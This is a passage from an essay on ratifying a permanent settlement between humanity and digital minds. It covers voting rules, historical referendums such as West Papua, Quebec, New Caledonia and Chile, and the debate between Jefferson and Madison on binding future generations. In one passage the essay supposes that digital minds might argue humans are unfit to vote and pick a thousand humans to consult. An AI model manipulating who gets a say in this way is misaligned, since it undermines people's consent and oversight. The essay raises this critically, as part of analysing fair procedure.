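A cap therefore prevents swamping, but a united digital bloc could still push through a settlement that most humans rejected. With a 10% cap, raising the threshold to 55% of all votes would guarantee that most humans supported the settlement. But then 61.1% of humans could impose it on digital minds that had unanimously refused it.

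Under separate ratification, humans and digital minds hold their own votes, and the settlement takes effect only if both accept it. Neither side can then outvote the other, and humans gain nothing by arguing about the size of a cap. Critics will object that this is unequal, since if there were a trillion digital minds, each human would have about 170 times as much influence on the outcome as each of them. This would be a strong objection if humans and digital minds were already one political community. But a settlement is a bargain between two parties, like a treaty between two countries, where the larger population doesn't get a greater say.

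There is also a practical argument for separate votes. Humans and digital minds would both have to accept the rules of a common electorate, including any cap, before its votes could bind them. If humans set the cap alone, digital minds could fairly call the vote rigged. So even a plan for one electorate seems to need each side's separate agreement at least once.

Holding separate votes for humans and digital minds doesn't settle where emulations should vote. Suppose a woman has her brain emulated shortly before she dies. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can count as the person's survival, and that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever they run on. That would make it hard to justify removing her from the human electorate. But if emulations vote as humans, the human electorate could include copies too, so it would need the vote-sharing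 rule as much as the digital electorate. Without it, one digital mind with a billion copies could outvote every other digital mind.

### Persons, states or both

Even if humans vote separately from digital minds and everyone agrees who is human, they could count votes by person or by state. Suppose a world has five states, one with 60 million voters and the others with 10 million each.

| State | Voters | Yes votes | State's answer |
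|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 60 million | 48 million (80%) | Yes |
| Four small states, each | 10 million | 4 million (40%) | No |
| Whole world | 100 million | 64 million (64%) | One yes, four no |

Suppose one large state has 60% of all voters and four small states share the rest. If the large state strongly supports a settlement and the small ones reject it, the settlement could pass easily under one person, one vote but would lose four to one under one state, one vote. The reverse can also happen. If 20% of voters in the large state and 60% in each small state said yes, four of the five states would accept a settlement that 64% of voters opposed.

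India and China have about 35% of the world's people but only two of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The 97 least populous members form a majority, yet together they have roughly 300 million people, less than 4% of humanity. Counting by states gives a voter in Tuvalu about 150,000 times the weight of a voter in India.

The argument for counting states is that they would have to carry out a settlement, and that a few giant neighbours might otherwise decide a small nation's future. But states can multiply too, though more slowly than software. When the United Nations began, the Soviet Union secured separate seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which it controlled. If each state had one vote on what happens to the galaxies, governments would have a reason to split their countries on paper.

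A double majority requires most people and most states to agree. Switzerland and Australia use versions of it to amend their constitutions. In the example, the settlement fails in both cases, so neither the large state nor the small states can impose it on the other. But small groups can also block a settlement. Just over 15 million voters in three of the small states could stop one that the other 85 million wanted. In the real world, less than 2% of humanity could do so through narrow majorities in the 97 smallest countries.

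Whether this is too much caution depends mainly on whether people can safely wait after a no and try again with better terms.

### What dissenters are owed

If 60% of human adults accepted the settlement, about 2.4 billion would have voted against it. People who lose an ordinary election can hope to win the next one, but the example settlement would still bind these dissenters even if they persuaded everyone else fifty years later. Abizadeh thinks simple majority voting is illegitimate where an entrenched majority can impose laws on a minority without giving it reasons. By that standard, a vote on the finished terms would not be enough, and the majority would also owe dissenters a real part in drafting them and serious answers to their objections.

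Dissenters would also need protection from other humans. The example settlement gives 0.01% of resources to humanity but doesn't specify how to divide that share, so the majority could keep everything. Constitutions deal with similar risks by protecting some rights from ordinary votes, as the American Bill of Rights does. One candidate for such a right is the quadrillionth of the accessible universe that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for each person. Guaranteeing it would leave most of humanity's share open to collective decisions.

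Exit is harder to provide. Dissenters could perhaps take their shares and live apart, under their own laws, in a region that kept out digital minds. This would satisfy people who mainly wanted to be left alone. Leaving would be a real choice only if the region had adequate food, medicine and defence, and if people could move there without losing their families or savings. Even then, treaty bots would stop them from claiming anything more, so they would still be subject to the settlement. Abizadeh, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that a slave whose master allows him plenty of good options is still unfree, because he remains subject to somebody else's will.

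Moving away would not resolve the objections of someone who thinks it is wrong to create digital minds, or that humans are cheating them. Dissenting digital minds might be even worse off if someone on the winning side controls their hardware. A settlement could probably offer such dissenters at most the freedom to keep arguing and a procedure for reopening the terms.

### What evidence could settle

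Some of these disagreements are about facts. Goldstein and Salib say that the best remedy for copied voters depends on whether AIs have well-being that matters and how it compares with human well-being. It would also help to know whether copies come to think independently after a few years, whether inspectors can count the minds on private hardware, and how quickly humans lose bargaining power by waiting. If inspectors couldn't count the minds, a limit on reproduction would be useless and a cap would look much better.

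Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts, including what each voting rule would lead to. People could differ on whether having an interest in a decision is enough to earn a vote or whether a person must be subject to it. They could also differ on whether to count people or states, whether being human is a reason for a separate vote, and how large a minority should be able to block a permanent agreement.

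Organizers may not always have to choose one rule before the vote. They could publish the result under several, counting by persons and by states, with and without 16-year-olds, and with emulations on the human side or the digital side. They could then treat the settlement as accepted only if it passed every count. The Good Friday Agreement came close to this. It passed in both parts of Ireland and, according to the estimates that Arrhenius cites, won the support of about 96% of Catholics and 52% of Protestants in Northern Ireland. If the Protestant figure had been 48%, the agreement would still have passed, but many unionists would have had a much better case that their community had not consented. Someone would still have to choose which counts to include, and each extra one makes approval harder. But if a settlement passed them all, few people could blame the result on how the electorate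 was defined.

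## What votes on constitutions and sovereignty have shown

No vote has ever included all of humanity. The nearest precedents are votes in which a population chose which state to belong to or which constitution to live under. These choices are hard for the losers to reverse, as a lasting settlement with digital minds would be.

The table covers four such disputes. A yes vote meant joining Indonesia for West Papua, sovereignty for Quebec and New Caledonia, and a new constitution for Chile.

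| Vote | Who could vote | Needed to pass | Turnout | Yes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Papua, 1969 | 1,022 people whom Indonesian officials chose | Consensus | All | 100% | Many Papuans still reject it |
| Quebec, 1995 | About 5.1 million adult citizens living there | Simple majority | 93.5% | 49.4% | Both sides accepted it |
| New Caledonia, 2018 | About 174,000, mostly long-term residents | Simple majority | 81.0% | 43.3% | Both sides accepted it |
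| New Caledonia, 2020 | About 181,000, same rules | Simple majority | 85.7% | 46.7% | Both sides accepted it |
| New Caledonia, 2021 | About 184,000, same rules | Simple majority | 43.9% | 3.5% | Independence parties rejected it |
| Chile, 2022 | About 15 million, with compulsory voting | Simple majority | 85.9% | 38.1% | Both sides accepted it |
| Chile, 2023 | About 15 million, with compulsory voting | Simple majority | 84.5% | 44.2% | Both sides accepted it |

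### West Papua, 1969

When Indonesia became independent in 1949, the Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea and later began preparing its people for independence. Indonesia claimed the territory as part of the former Dutch colony and threatened to invade. The United States, which feared that Indonesia would side with the Soviet Union, pressed the Dutch to give way, and in 1962 the Netherlands and Indonesia signed the New York Agreement. No Papuan took part in the negotiations, as the legal scholar Musgrave points out in *An analysis of the 1969 Act of Free Choice in West Papua*.

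The agreement gave Indonesia control of the territory from 1963, after a few months of UN administration, and required it to hold an "act of free choice" before the end of 1969. All adults would be eligible to take part in deciding whether to "remain with Indonesia" or cut ties with it. Musgrave objects that the territory was not yet part of Indonesia, since the UN had listed it as a separate non-self-governing territory in 1960. The question therefore presented joining Indonesia as keeping the status quo.

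Indonesia banned all Papuan political parties within days of taking over, and its army killed many thousands of people while suppressing a rebellion. Indonesia then replaced the ballot with *musyawarah*, or consultation aimed at consensus. Officials picked 1,022 representatives from a population of roughly 800,000 and kept them isolated before the vote. All of them chose Indonesia, and according to Musgrave there is very credible evidence that Indonesian officials had bribed, threatened or otherwise intimidated most or all of them.

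Musgrave reports that the UN's own experts privately thought about 95% of Papuans wanted independence. In a declassified cable published by the National Security Archive (2004), an American research group, the American ambassador estimated that "possibly 85 to 90%" sympathized with the independence movement. Both figures are guesses by outsiders, but these outsiders had no reason to exaggerate Papuan opposition to Indonesian rule. According to the cables, the UN's representative had accepted by October 1968, nine months before the voting began, that no result other than Indonesian rule was conceivable.

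The UN General Assembly's *Agreement between the Republic of Indonesia and the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1969), which took note of the result of West New Guinea's Act of Free Choice, passed by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions. Seven years earlier, the UN's chief lawyer had advised that the wishes of the local population should be paramount. The Assembly had the authority to object, but most governments cared more about good relations with Indonesia.

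Indonesia justified the method by arguing that Papuans were too "primitive" for Western voting procedures. The American embassy agreed, and one ambassador wrote that free elections would be "more of a farce than any rigged mechanism Indonesia could devise". Digital minds could make a similar argument about humans and propose consulting a thousand capable people, whom the digital minds might be best placed to identify.

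Indonesia has governed the territory ever since. In September 2026 the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum recognized its sovereignty there while planning a human rights mission (Fiji Sun, 2026, *Rabuka, Marape to lead Pacific mission on West Papua human rights*). Later that month an Indonesian diplomat told critics at the UN that a serious discussion "must reflect the full picture", including abuses allegedly committed by armed groups (Tanamal, 2026, *Indonesia pushes back against renewed Papua scrutiny*). In December, unrest killed at least 62 people (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Death Toll Rises To 62 In Unrest In Indonesia's Papua Region*). The immediate cause was a fatal fire at a student dormitory and false rumours about it, so the deaths should not be blamed on the 1969 vote. Many Papuans still dispute that vote, and Musgrave argues that they are still legally entitled to a real one.

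### Quebec, 1995

Quebec's government asked voters whether the mainly French-speaking Canadian province should become sovereign after formally offering Canada "a new economic and political partnership". The question was more than forty words long and referred to a bill and an agreement between party leaders. Federalists complained that it hid what was at stake, and cited polls in which many Yes voters expected a sovereign Quebec to remain part of Canada.

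In Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, No won by about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. Officials rejected about 86,000 ballots, many of them in strongly federalist districts, so a few decisions at polling stations could have changed the outcome of a slightly closer vote. The Yes side accepted its defeat, which was easier to do because a future government could hold another referendum.

It is much less clear that everyone would have accepted a narrow Yes. The federal government had not promised to recognize one. The Cree, an indigenous people whose lands cover much of northern Quebec, had held their own referendum a few days earlier, and about 96% had voted to stay in Canada. If Quebec could leave Canada by majority vote, the Cree could reasonably ask why they couldn't leave Quebec in the same way.

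The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede on its own. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court based its answer on principles it found underlying the constitution, including democracy, federalism, the rule of law and respect for minorities. The judges held unanimously that neither Canadian nor international law allowed unilateral secession. But if a clear majority voted for secession on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate. Representatives of that majority would have to negotiate with those of "the clear majority of Canada as a whole, whatever that may be", as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Supreme Court Breaks New Ground* quotes the judges.

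On this view, a referendum gives one side a mandate to seek terms and obliges the other side to listen, but it doesn't settle the terms. Humanity could similarly vote to open negotiations on a settlement with digital minds and vote again on the result, so the first vote wouldn't bind anyone to terms that hadn't yet been written.

The court left politicians to decide what counts as clear. Under the Clarity Act of 2000, the Canadian House of Commons judges whether the question is clear before a vote and whether the majority is clear afterwards. A question fails if it only asks for a mandate to negotiate, or if it mixes secession with other possible arrangements with Canada, as the 1995 question did. The Act does not set a percentage for a clear majority. Quebec responded the same year with its own law, under which half the valid votes plus one is enough.

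So the two sides have never agreed on a threshold, and they may soon need one. The Parti Québécois, which favours independence, came first in the provincial election of 5 October 2026 with about 28% of the vote. It has promised a third referendum after Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, though it lacks a majority in the legislature (Boursorama, 2026, *Le Québec "mérite" d'être "un pays", dit son nouveau dirigeant indépendantiste*). Two weeks later, only 24% of voters in the province of Alberta supported holding an independence referendum there, according to Mediafax's *Premieră în Canada*, so the choice of threshold made no difference.

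### New Caledonia, 2018 to 2021

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific. Its indigenous people, the Kanak, make up about two-fifths of the population and mostly favour independence, while most people of European descent want to stay French. After violence in the 1980s, the two sides and the French government reached agreements that postponed the decision. The second, the Nouméa Accord of 1998, allowed up to three referendums on independence, and 72% of the territory's voters approved the accord.

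The accord also settled who could vote. The electorate consisted mainly of Kanak people and of residents who had lived there continuously since the end of 1994. This excluded about a sixth of the people on the general electoral roll in 2018. France normally lets citizens vote where they live, but the loyalists accepted the restriction as part of the bargain, since recent arrivals from France would otherwise have decided the future of the people already there. Political theorists have found no general solution to the boundary problem, the question of who should be included in the electorate, but the two sides negotiated a boundary that both accepted for twenty years.

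In 2018 and 2020, voters said whether they wanted New Caledonia "to accede to full sovereignty and become independent". The No side won by about 13 points in 2018 and by less than 7 in 2020. Both sides recognized these results, partly because the independence parties were gaining ground and had another vote to come.

The French government set the third vote for December 2021. A wave of Covid-19 had just killed more than 250 people, many of them Kanak, and the independence parties asked for a delay because mourning customs made it impossible to campaign. When the government refused, they boycotted the vote. No won with 96.5%, but fewer people voted No than in 2020, about 41% of registered voters compared with about 45%. The landslide came entirely from lower turnout.

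France's highest administrative court upheld the result in 2022. The loyalists concluded that the accord had come to an end and that the restrictions on voting should end too. In 2024 the French parliament backed a constitutional change that would have let people with ten years' residence vote in provincial elections, which also use a restricted roll. Fourteen people died in the riots that followed, and President Macron suspended the reform. In July 2025 negotiators signed a new agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a "State of New Caledonia" within France. The main independence alliance disowned it the next month, although its own delegates had signed it.

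Holding the third vote was legal, but it lost the process much of the trust it had built up. A settlement with digital minds might lose trust in the same way if one side chose the date of the vote to suit itself. Keeping the roll frozen for so long is also a warning, because a boundary that was fair in 1998 seemed less fair to people who had moved there as children and still couldn't vote at thirty.

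### Chile, 2020 to 2023

Chile's constitution dates from 1980, when the dictator Augusto Pinochet put it to a referendum without an electoral roll and had blank ballots counted as votes in favour. Elected governments later amended it many times. After mass protests in 2019, the parties agreed to ask Chileans whether they wanted a new one, and 78% of voters said yes in October 2020.

Voters then elected a convention of 155 members, almost equally divided between men and women, with 17 seats for indigenous peoples. Independents and the left dominated it. Its draft had 388 articles, on subjects from indigenous courts to the rights of nature. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected it. The parties tried again with a panel of experts and a smaller elected council, in which the hard right was the largest group. Almost 56% rejected that council's draft in December 2023, and President Gabriel Boric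 said his government would not try a third time. The 1980 constitution is still in force.

Part of the explanation is that the electorate changed. Voting was voluntary in 2020, when about 7.5 million people took part, and compulsory in 2022, when 13 million did. Fewer than half of those eligible voted in the election that chose the convention's members. The convention could claim to represent the people who had turned out, but millions of others helped decide the result in 2022.

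Chile is the best evidence that a population can twice refuse terms from its own representatives without disaster. But refusal was fairly safe there because the existing constitution kept working. Chileans had voted overwhelmingly to replace that constitution but ended up keeping it, and a voter who disliked both drafts had no way to ask for a better one. If humans lost bargaining power every year they waited, two failed attempts at a settlement could hurt them far more than the four-year delay hurt Chile.

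### The Treaty of Waitangi, 1840

The Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials made with Māori chiefs in New Zealand, was not put to a vote, but in some ways it resembles a settlement with digital minds more closely than any referendum does. The parties differed greatly in technology, the terms had no end date, and one side wrote them. Māori outnumbered settlers at the time by perhaps 80,000 to 2,000, but by 1858 there were slightly more settlers than Māori. Humans might likewise sign a settlement while in a large majority and be outnumbered soon afterwards.

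The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the English draft into Māori overnight. The chiefs discussed it for a day before about 40 of them signed on 6 February 1840. More than 500 had signed by the end of the year, nearly all on the Māori text. Some important chiefs refused, but in May the British governor, William Hobson, proclaimed sovereignty over the whole country.

In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs gave up "sovereignty" and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text they gave up *kāwanatanga*, a word missionaries had coined from "governor", and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly "full chieftainship". A chief could easily have understood that the governor would control the settlers while he went on ruling his own people. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, found that the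 chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty.

For more than a century the stronger side's reading of the treaty prevailed. The government fought Māori tribes in the 1860s and confiscated large areas of land, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty. Māori now own only about 5% of the country's land. Repair began in 1975, when parliament created the Tribunal. From 1985 the Tribunal could investigate claims going back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal held that the treaty created a relationship like a partnership, in which each side must act in good faith. The government has since apologized to many tribes and paid more than NZ$2 billion in settlements, a small fraction of what they lost.

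The meaning of New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi is still contested. In November 2024, tens of thousands of people protested at parliament against a bill that would have defined the treaty's principles in a way many Māori thought would weaken it. Parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

The differences between the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi eventually helped Māori. Many lawyers interpret an ambiguous agreement against the party that drafted it, and the Māori text gave later courts and tribunals a basis for doing so. In a settlement with digital minds, the digital minds would probably write the detailed terms, and humans would read a summary in ordinary language. Humans would want the summary to prevail if the two conflicted, and it would be wise to agree on that before signing.

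### Standards for a valid choice

The UN and the Council of Europe have both tried to set out what makes such choices valid. Under UN General Assembly Resolution 1541, adopted in 1960, a colony can become self-governing by becoming independent, associating freely with an independent state, or integrating into one.

The resolution sets stricter conditions for choices that are harder to undo. It sets none for independence, which the Assembly regarded as the normal outcome. Free association requires a free and voluntary choice through informed and democratic processes, and the people must remain free to change their status later. Integration requires complete equality between the two peoples, an advanced stage of self-government, and an informed, impartial vote with universal adult suffrage. Musgrave attributes the strict conditions for integration to the Assembly's view that it was irreversible.

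This ordering also answers the argument that Papuans were too "primitive" to vote. In a resolution passed the day before Resolution 1541, the Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Under Resolution 1541, however, the same lack is a reason not to integrate. So if Indonesia was right that Papuans were unprepared, it should have postponed integration rather than let a thousand people decide for them. By the same reasoning, if humans aren't competent to judge a permanent settlement, they should not sign one yet.

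The example settlement would leave humans to govern themselves on Earth, which resembles free association. But it would not let them change their status, so it would have to meet the stricter conditions for integration. It would probably fail one of these, complete equality, because it divides resources so unevenly.

Between 1983 and 1990, Palau voted seven times on a compact of free association with the United States, under which the United States would provide money and defence in return for military access. Each time a majority voted yes, but fell short of the 75% that Palau's constitution required before the country could admit nuclear weapons. In 1992 voters reduced the requirement to a simple majority, and the compact passed the next year with 68%. Critics can reasonably say that the United States waited until it got the answer it wanted. A high threshold protects people less if the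 other side can keep asking while they grow tired or poor.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published a *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* in 2007 and revised it in 2022. The Code recommends a clear question that doesn't mislead voters or suggest an answer. It also recommends that voters receive the text and balanced information well before polling day, and that public authorities not spend public money on campaigning. The question in New Caledonia would easily meet the Code's standard for questions, while the ones in Quebec and West Papua would not.

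The Commission advises against requiring a minimum turnout, since such a rule in effect counts abstentions as no votes and lets opponents defeat a proposal by staying at home. New Caledonia's third vote is an awkward case for this advice, as a 50% turnout rule would have denied the No side a victory that its opponents never recognized. The status quo would have continued either way, because yes won only 3.5% of the vote.

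One alternative is to require yes votes from a minimum share of everyone registered. An opponent of a Scottish assembly added such a rule in the British parliament before Scotland's 1979 referendum on the plan. Yes won by 51.6% to 48.4%, but only 33% of the electorate had voted for it and the rule required 40%, so the assembly was not created. Many Scots thought this was cheating, and they got a parliament only after a second referendum in 1997. A demanding threshold is easier to defend if both sides agree to it. Before Montenegro's 2006 referendum on leaving its state union with Serbia, both camps accepted the European Union's proposal that independence should need 55% of the vote. Yes won 55.5%, and Serbia recognized the new state within weeks.

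### Does ratification make a constitution legitimate?

Even a well-run vote might not give a text the authority people expect. The constitutional lawyer Stephen Tierney defends referendums, with conditions, in *Constitutional Referendums* (2012). He responds to the objections that governments control the question and the timing, that voters don't deliberate, and that majorities override minorities. He argues that these faults come from bad design, and that rules about who writes the question, how campaigns are funded and how long people have to discuss it can largely correct them.

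Scotland's independence referendum of 2014, held after his book came out, is a good example of what he means. The Scottish government proposed to ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" An independent commission tested this wording on voters, found that "Do you agree" nudged people towards yes, and had it removed. The campaign lasted more than a year, 85% of the electorate voted, and 55% of voters said no. The Scottish government accepted the result, though it later asked for another referendum.

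In *Constitutional Ratification without Reason* (2022), the political theorist Jeffrey Lenowitz argues that constitution-makers hold ratifying votes out of habit and that the usual justifications are weak. Voters can only accept or reject the whole text, so they have little part in writing it. Some vote yes because they like the text and others because they fear what will happen if it fails, and the result doesn't distinguish between them. He also doubts that ratification reliably makes people regard a constitution as legitimate.

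Some historical cases support Lenowitz. India's 1950 constitution was never put to a popular vote, yet Indians have long treated it as their own. Pinochet's constitution won a referendum, but many Chileans continued to resent its origins. Chile's experience also weakens the common idea that drafters write more acceptable texts when they know a vote is coming. The bodies that drafted new constitutions there in 2022 and 2023 knew their texts would go to a vote, and most voters rejected both.

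But Indians, like the Japanese, could change a constitution they had never voted for, and India's parliament has amended its constitution more than a hundred times. If a settlement can't be changed, the vote at the start is the only chance anyone gets to accept or reject it, so the Indian example isn't a good reason to drop that vote. Lenowitz's objection also applies less to rejection than to approval. It may be unclear why a yes vote gives a text authority, but when 62% of Chileans rejected a constitution, it was obviously right not to impose it on them.

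Tierney's conditions would also be hard to meet worldwide. Scotland had about 4.3 million registered voters, a single public debate, a free press and an independent body to test the referendum question. Arranging the same for 5.9 billion adults, who speak hundreds of languages and some of whom live under governments that censor the news, would take years even if every government cooperated.

### What a world vote would lack

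In most of these cases the losers accepted the result when they had agreed beforehand on who could vote and when losing left them with something tolerable. The evidence that a clear question helps is more mixed, because Quebec's question was confusing and both sides still accepted the answer. But the status quo won in Quebec, in New Caledonia and twice in Chile, so the losers gave up only a change they had hoped for. A yes vote on a permanent settlement would take something away from the losers for good, so the best comparisons are votes that changed who ruled.

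East Timor is the hardest of these cases. Indonesia invaded the former Portuguese colony in 1975, and in 1999 it allowed the UN to run a vote there on autonomy within Indonesia. Musgrave reports that 78.5% voted for independence. Militias that the Indonesian army had supported then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the capital before Indonesia, under international pressure, admitted an Australian-led force. The ballot was fair, but foreign soldiers were needed to put the result into effect.

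Outsiders or independent courts had a part in every other case. The European Union brokered Montenegro's threshold, Canada's judges defined the duty to negotiate, and French judges ruled on the boycotted vote. Courts can also cancel a vote, as Romania's constitutional court did with a presidential election in 2024. Outside involvement doesn't guarantee fairness, since the United States and the UN both helped a fraud succeed in West Papua. But the UN's involvement there gave the losers someone to appeal to. In 2004, Archbishop Desmond Tutu and 88 Irish members of parliament were among those asking the UN to review its part in the 1969 vote, according to the National Security Archive.

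If all of humanity voted, the only outsiders would be the digital minds, who would be the other party to the agreement. Countries could send observers to one another's polling stations, and judges from many countries could hear complaints about the count. This would help if one government cheated, but much less if most governments wanted the same answer, as most did when the General Assembly considered West Papua. Humans and digital minds could set up a joint tribunal, but its authority would come from the agreement in dispute, and it would have its own army only if the two sides gave it one.

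## Whether one generation can bind the next

Even a vote of every living adult would leave out people not yet born. According to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), about 132.5 million babies are born each year. At that rate, within 63 years the number of people born under a settlement would pass the 8.3 billion alive when it began.

Lawyers use the term "dead-hand problem" for the way people now dead govern the living through rules that are hard to change. Those who take the problem most seriously defend generational sovereignty, the claim that each generation is entitled to govern itself free of its predecessors' decisions.

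### Jefferson's nineteen years

The best-known argument for generational sovereignty comes from *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789 that Jefferson wrote as American minister in Paris, when the French were beginning to write a constitution. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that a man's land stops being his when he dies, and that his heirs or creditors get it only because the laws of their society give it to them. He thought that no such law governs relations between whole generations, so they stand toward each other as independent nations do.

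Sloan (1993) notes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* that writers on natural law had insisted on a similar principle since at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson's next step, calculating how long a generation's authority lasts, was more unusual.

He began with an imaginary generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could bind themselves for 34 years at the age of 21, but for only one year at 54. Real generations change every day, so he let the term run from the date of a contract until most of the people who were adults on that date had died. To find its length he used a table by the naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at death of 23,994 people. A society with that many births a year, and deaths at those ages, would always have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of these adults would be dead in 18 years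 and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. (Another printed version of the letter, in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, gives 34 years as the life of a constitution.)

One number in Jefferson's letter must be wrong. He says 18,675 people turn 21 each year. That would require at least 392,000 people under 21, but his totals allow only about 269,000. His result still seems sound. The French mathematician Condorcet, his friend in Paris, made a similar estimate in 1789 and got about 20 years if adulthood starts at 21 and 18 years if it starts at 25. McLean (2009), in *Thomas Jefferson, James Madison, probability and constitutions*, concludes that the two passages are so similar that the men probably worked together.

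Jefferson was thinking mainly of public debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money in Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, on condition that France would pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝% of the loan every year for ever. (This is the yearly interest on a 5% loan once the lender has added 19 years of unpaid interest to the debt.) Jefferson thought the next generation would owe nothing. The example settlement resembles this loan in one way, because the people who signed it would get safety at once and give up galaxies that only their distant descendants could hope to reach.

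Jefferson set the same limit for constitutions and laws. Enforcing one for longer than 19 years, he wrote, "is an act of force, and not of right". He knew that people could repeal a law they disliked, but he thought repeal was much harder than letting a law lapse, because the people cannot easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Humans could not repeal the example settlement on their own.

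Jefferson would also have rejected digital minds' argument that they had relied on the bargain. He wrote that people who had paid for old hereditary privileges were good-faith buyers of "what the seller had no right to convey".

Jefferson didn't always live by his theory that one generation's laws and debts expire after 19 years. As president he bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and neither government expected the land to return to France in 1822. If nations could transfer territory for only one generation, most borders would be invalid by now. Someone who agrees with Jefferson could say that borders last because people on both sides still accept them, but many borders last without that acceptance, and few people want to reopen them all.

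### The calculation today

Jefferson's method gives a longer term now because people live longer. Half of the people over 21 would be dead in about 29 years, based on the 2026 survival figures on GeoRank, a statistics site that uses United Nations life tables.

But Jefferson's imaginary society never grows, so one person comes of age for each adult who dies. Newcomers therefore become the majority when half the original adults have died. The real world has far more young adults than old ones, so the two events happen at different times. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's estimate for each age group, and *How many children under 5 worldwide?* gives the number of people under 18. The table combines these figures with the survival rates and a constant 132.5 million births a year.

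| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| Jefferson's own figure, adults over 21 | 19 |
| Jefferson's method with 2026 survival rates, adults over 21 | 29 |
| Jefferson's method with 2026 survival rates, adults over 18 | 30 |
| Until half of the adults actually alive in 2026 have died | 36 |
| Until most adults are people who were too young to vote in 2026 or not yet born | 29 |

If the world voted on a settlement this year, most adults in 2055 would have had no vote on it. By 2076, only about one adult in five would have been old enough to vote at the time.

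Condorcet's reasoning supports counting newcomers rather than deaths. He held that people who vote against a law have still agreed to accept the majority's decision, so a majority vote is a sort of unanimous consent. In his view, that consent lasts only while the people who were citizens at the time of the vote remain the majority. Counting newcomers also copes better with medical progress, which digital minds might speed up enormously. If nobody died, the death count would never reach half of today's adults, but newcomers would still outnumber them after about 44 years.

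Jefferson's rule gives odd results for digital minds. They need not die, so those who signed a settlement could still be running in 500 years. But if their population doubled every month, as software easily could, most of them would be newcomers after a month, and their side's consent would have expired. The rule therefore must specify whether a copy inherits its original's promises. It seems reasonable that a fresh copy does, since it remembers making them.

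### Paine and the French declaration

Edmund Burke argued in 1790 that the English could not depose their kings at will, because Parliament had bound itself and its posterity to the monarchy "for ever" in 1689. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it. He called governing from beyond the grave the most ridiculous and insolent tyranny.

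Paine was more accepting of old laws than Jefferson. He thought a law stays in force because nobody has repealed it, and that leaving it alone counts as consent. This seems right where repeal is easy, but it would not apply to the example settlement, which humans could not repeal.

Article 28 of the declaration of rights in France's 1793 constitution provides that a people always has the right to revise, reform and change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Voters approved the constitution, but the revolutionary government suspended it until peace, and France replaced it in 1795 before it ever took effect. Article 28 itself binds later generations, though only to leave their successors free.

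### Madison's reply

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called Jefferson's idea "a great one" but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs". He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws that contain promises the legislature cannot take back, and ordinary laws, and he raised a different objection to Jefferson's rule for each.

For constitutions, his objections were practical. A government that people kept revising would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought even the most rational government needs. Each revision would stir up factions that might not otherwise exist. And if the people failed to renew the constitution in time, there would be no government.

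James Madison objected that if ordinary laws expired every 19 years, as Thomas Jefferson had proposed, most property rights would expire with them unless legislators renewed the laws beforehand. He thought property would lose value as the date approached, steady work would seem less worthwhile, and shrewd speculators would have an advantage over everyone else. A settlement that expired on a fixed date would have similar effects, and digital minds are likely to be better speculators than humans.

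A settlement would fall into Madison's class of irrevocable promises, where he thought Jefferson was wrong in theory as well as in practice. Madison argued that nature may give the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. Some debts also pay for things that later people need, such as repelling a conquest, "the evils of which descend through many generations". He thought that the United States' own debt from the war of independence was mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that 19 years might not be enough to pay it off.

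Madison's test is that what the living owe must not exceed the benefits the dead have left them. He admitted that few national debts would pass it. Peace with digital minds might be the best thing one generation could leave to the next, so a settlement could pass if it prevented a war that humans would otherwise have lost. But nobody has improved the distant galaxies, and on Madison's own argument the dead have no say over things still in their natural state. His reply therefore supports passing on the duty to keep the peace much better than it supports a permanent division of the universe. A debt also ends when it is paid, whereas no payment would release later humans from the 0.01% limit.

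Madison's last argument was that society cannot do without tacit assent. He argued that majority rule does not come from nature, so everyone must at some point have agreed to it. Without tacit assent, nobody who came of age would be bound by the majority until she had expressly accepted its rule. This is a good objection to Jefferson, whose calculation relied on majorities throughout. But society's need for consent does not show that people have given it, as Hume had pointed out about governments in general. Madison himself wanted to keep Jefferson's principle "as a salutary curb" on generations that might impose unjust burdens on their successors.

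### Overlapping generations and inherited rules

Forty-one years before Jefferson wrote, Hume argued that generations cannot each start afresh. If people came and went all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each new generation could choose its own government. But people are born and die every hour, so newcomers have to conform to the existing constitution if government is to be stable.

Jefferson's calculation answers part of this, because it shows that one can set a date even when generations overlap. But the wait would be unequal. A girl who turned 18 the day after the world vote would be 47 before people who came of age after it were the majority, while a boy who turned 18 just before the 29 years were up would hardly have to wait. Overlap also makes generations less like independent nations than Jefferson supposed. Most voters have or expect to have children, and nearly all know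 some, so they have reason to care how a settlement will work in 2100, though much less reason to care about 2500.

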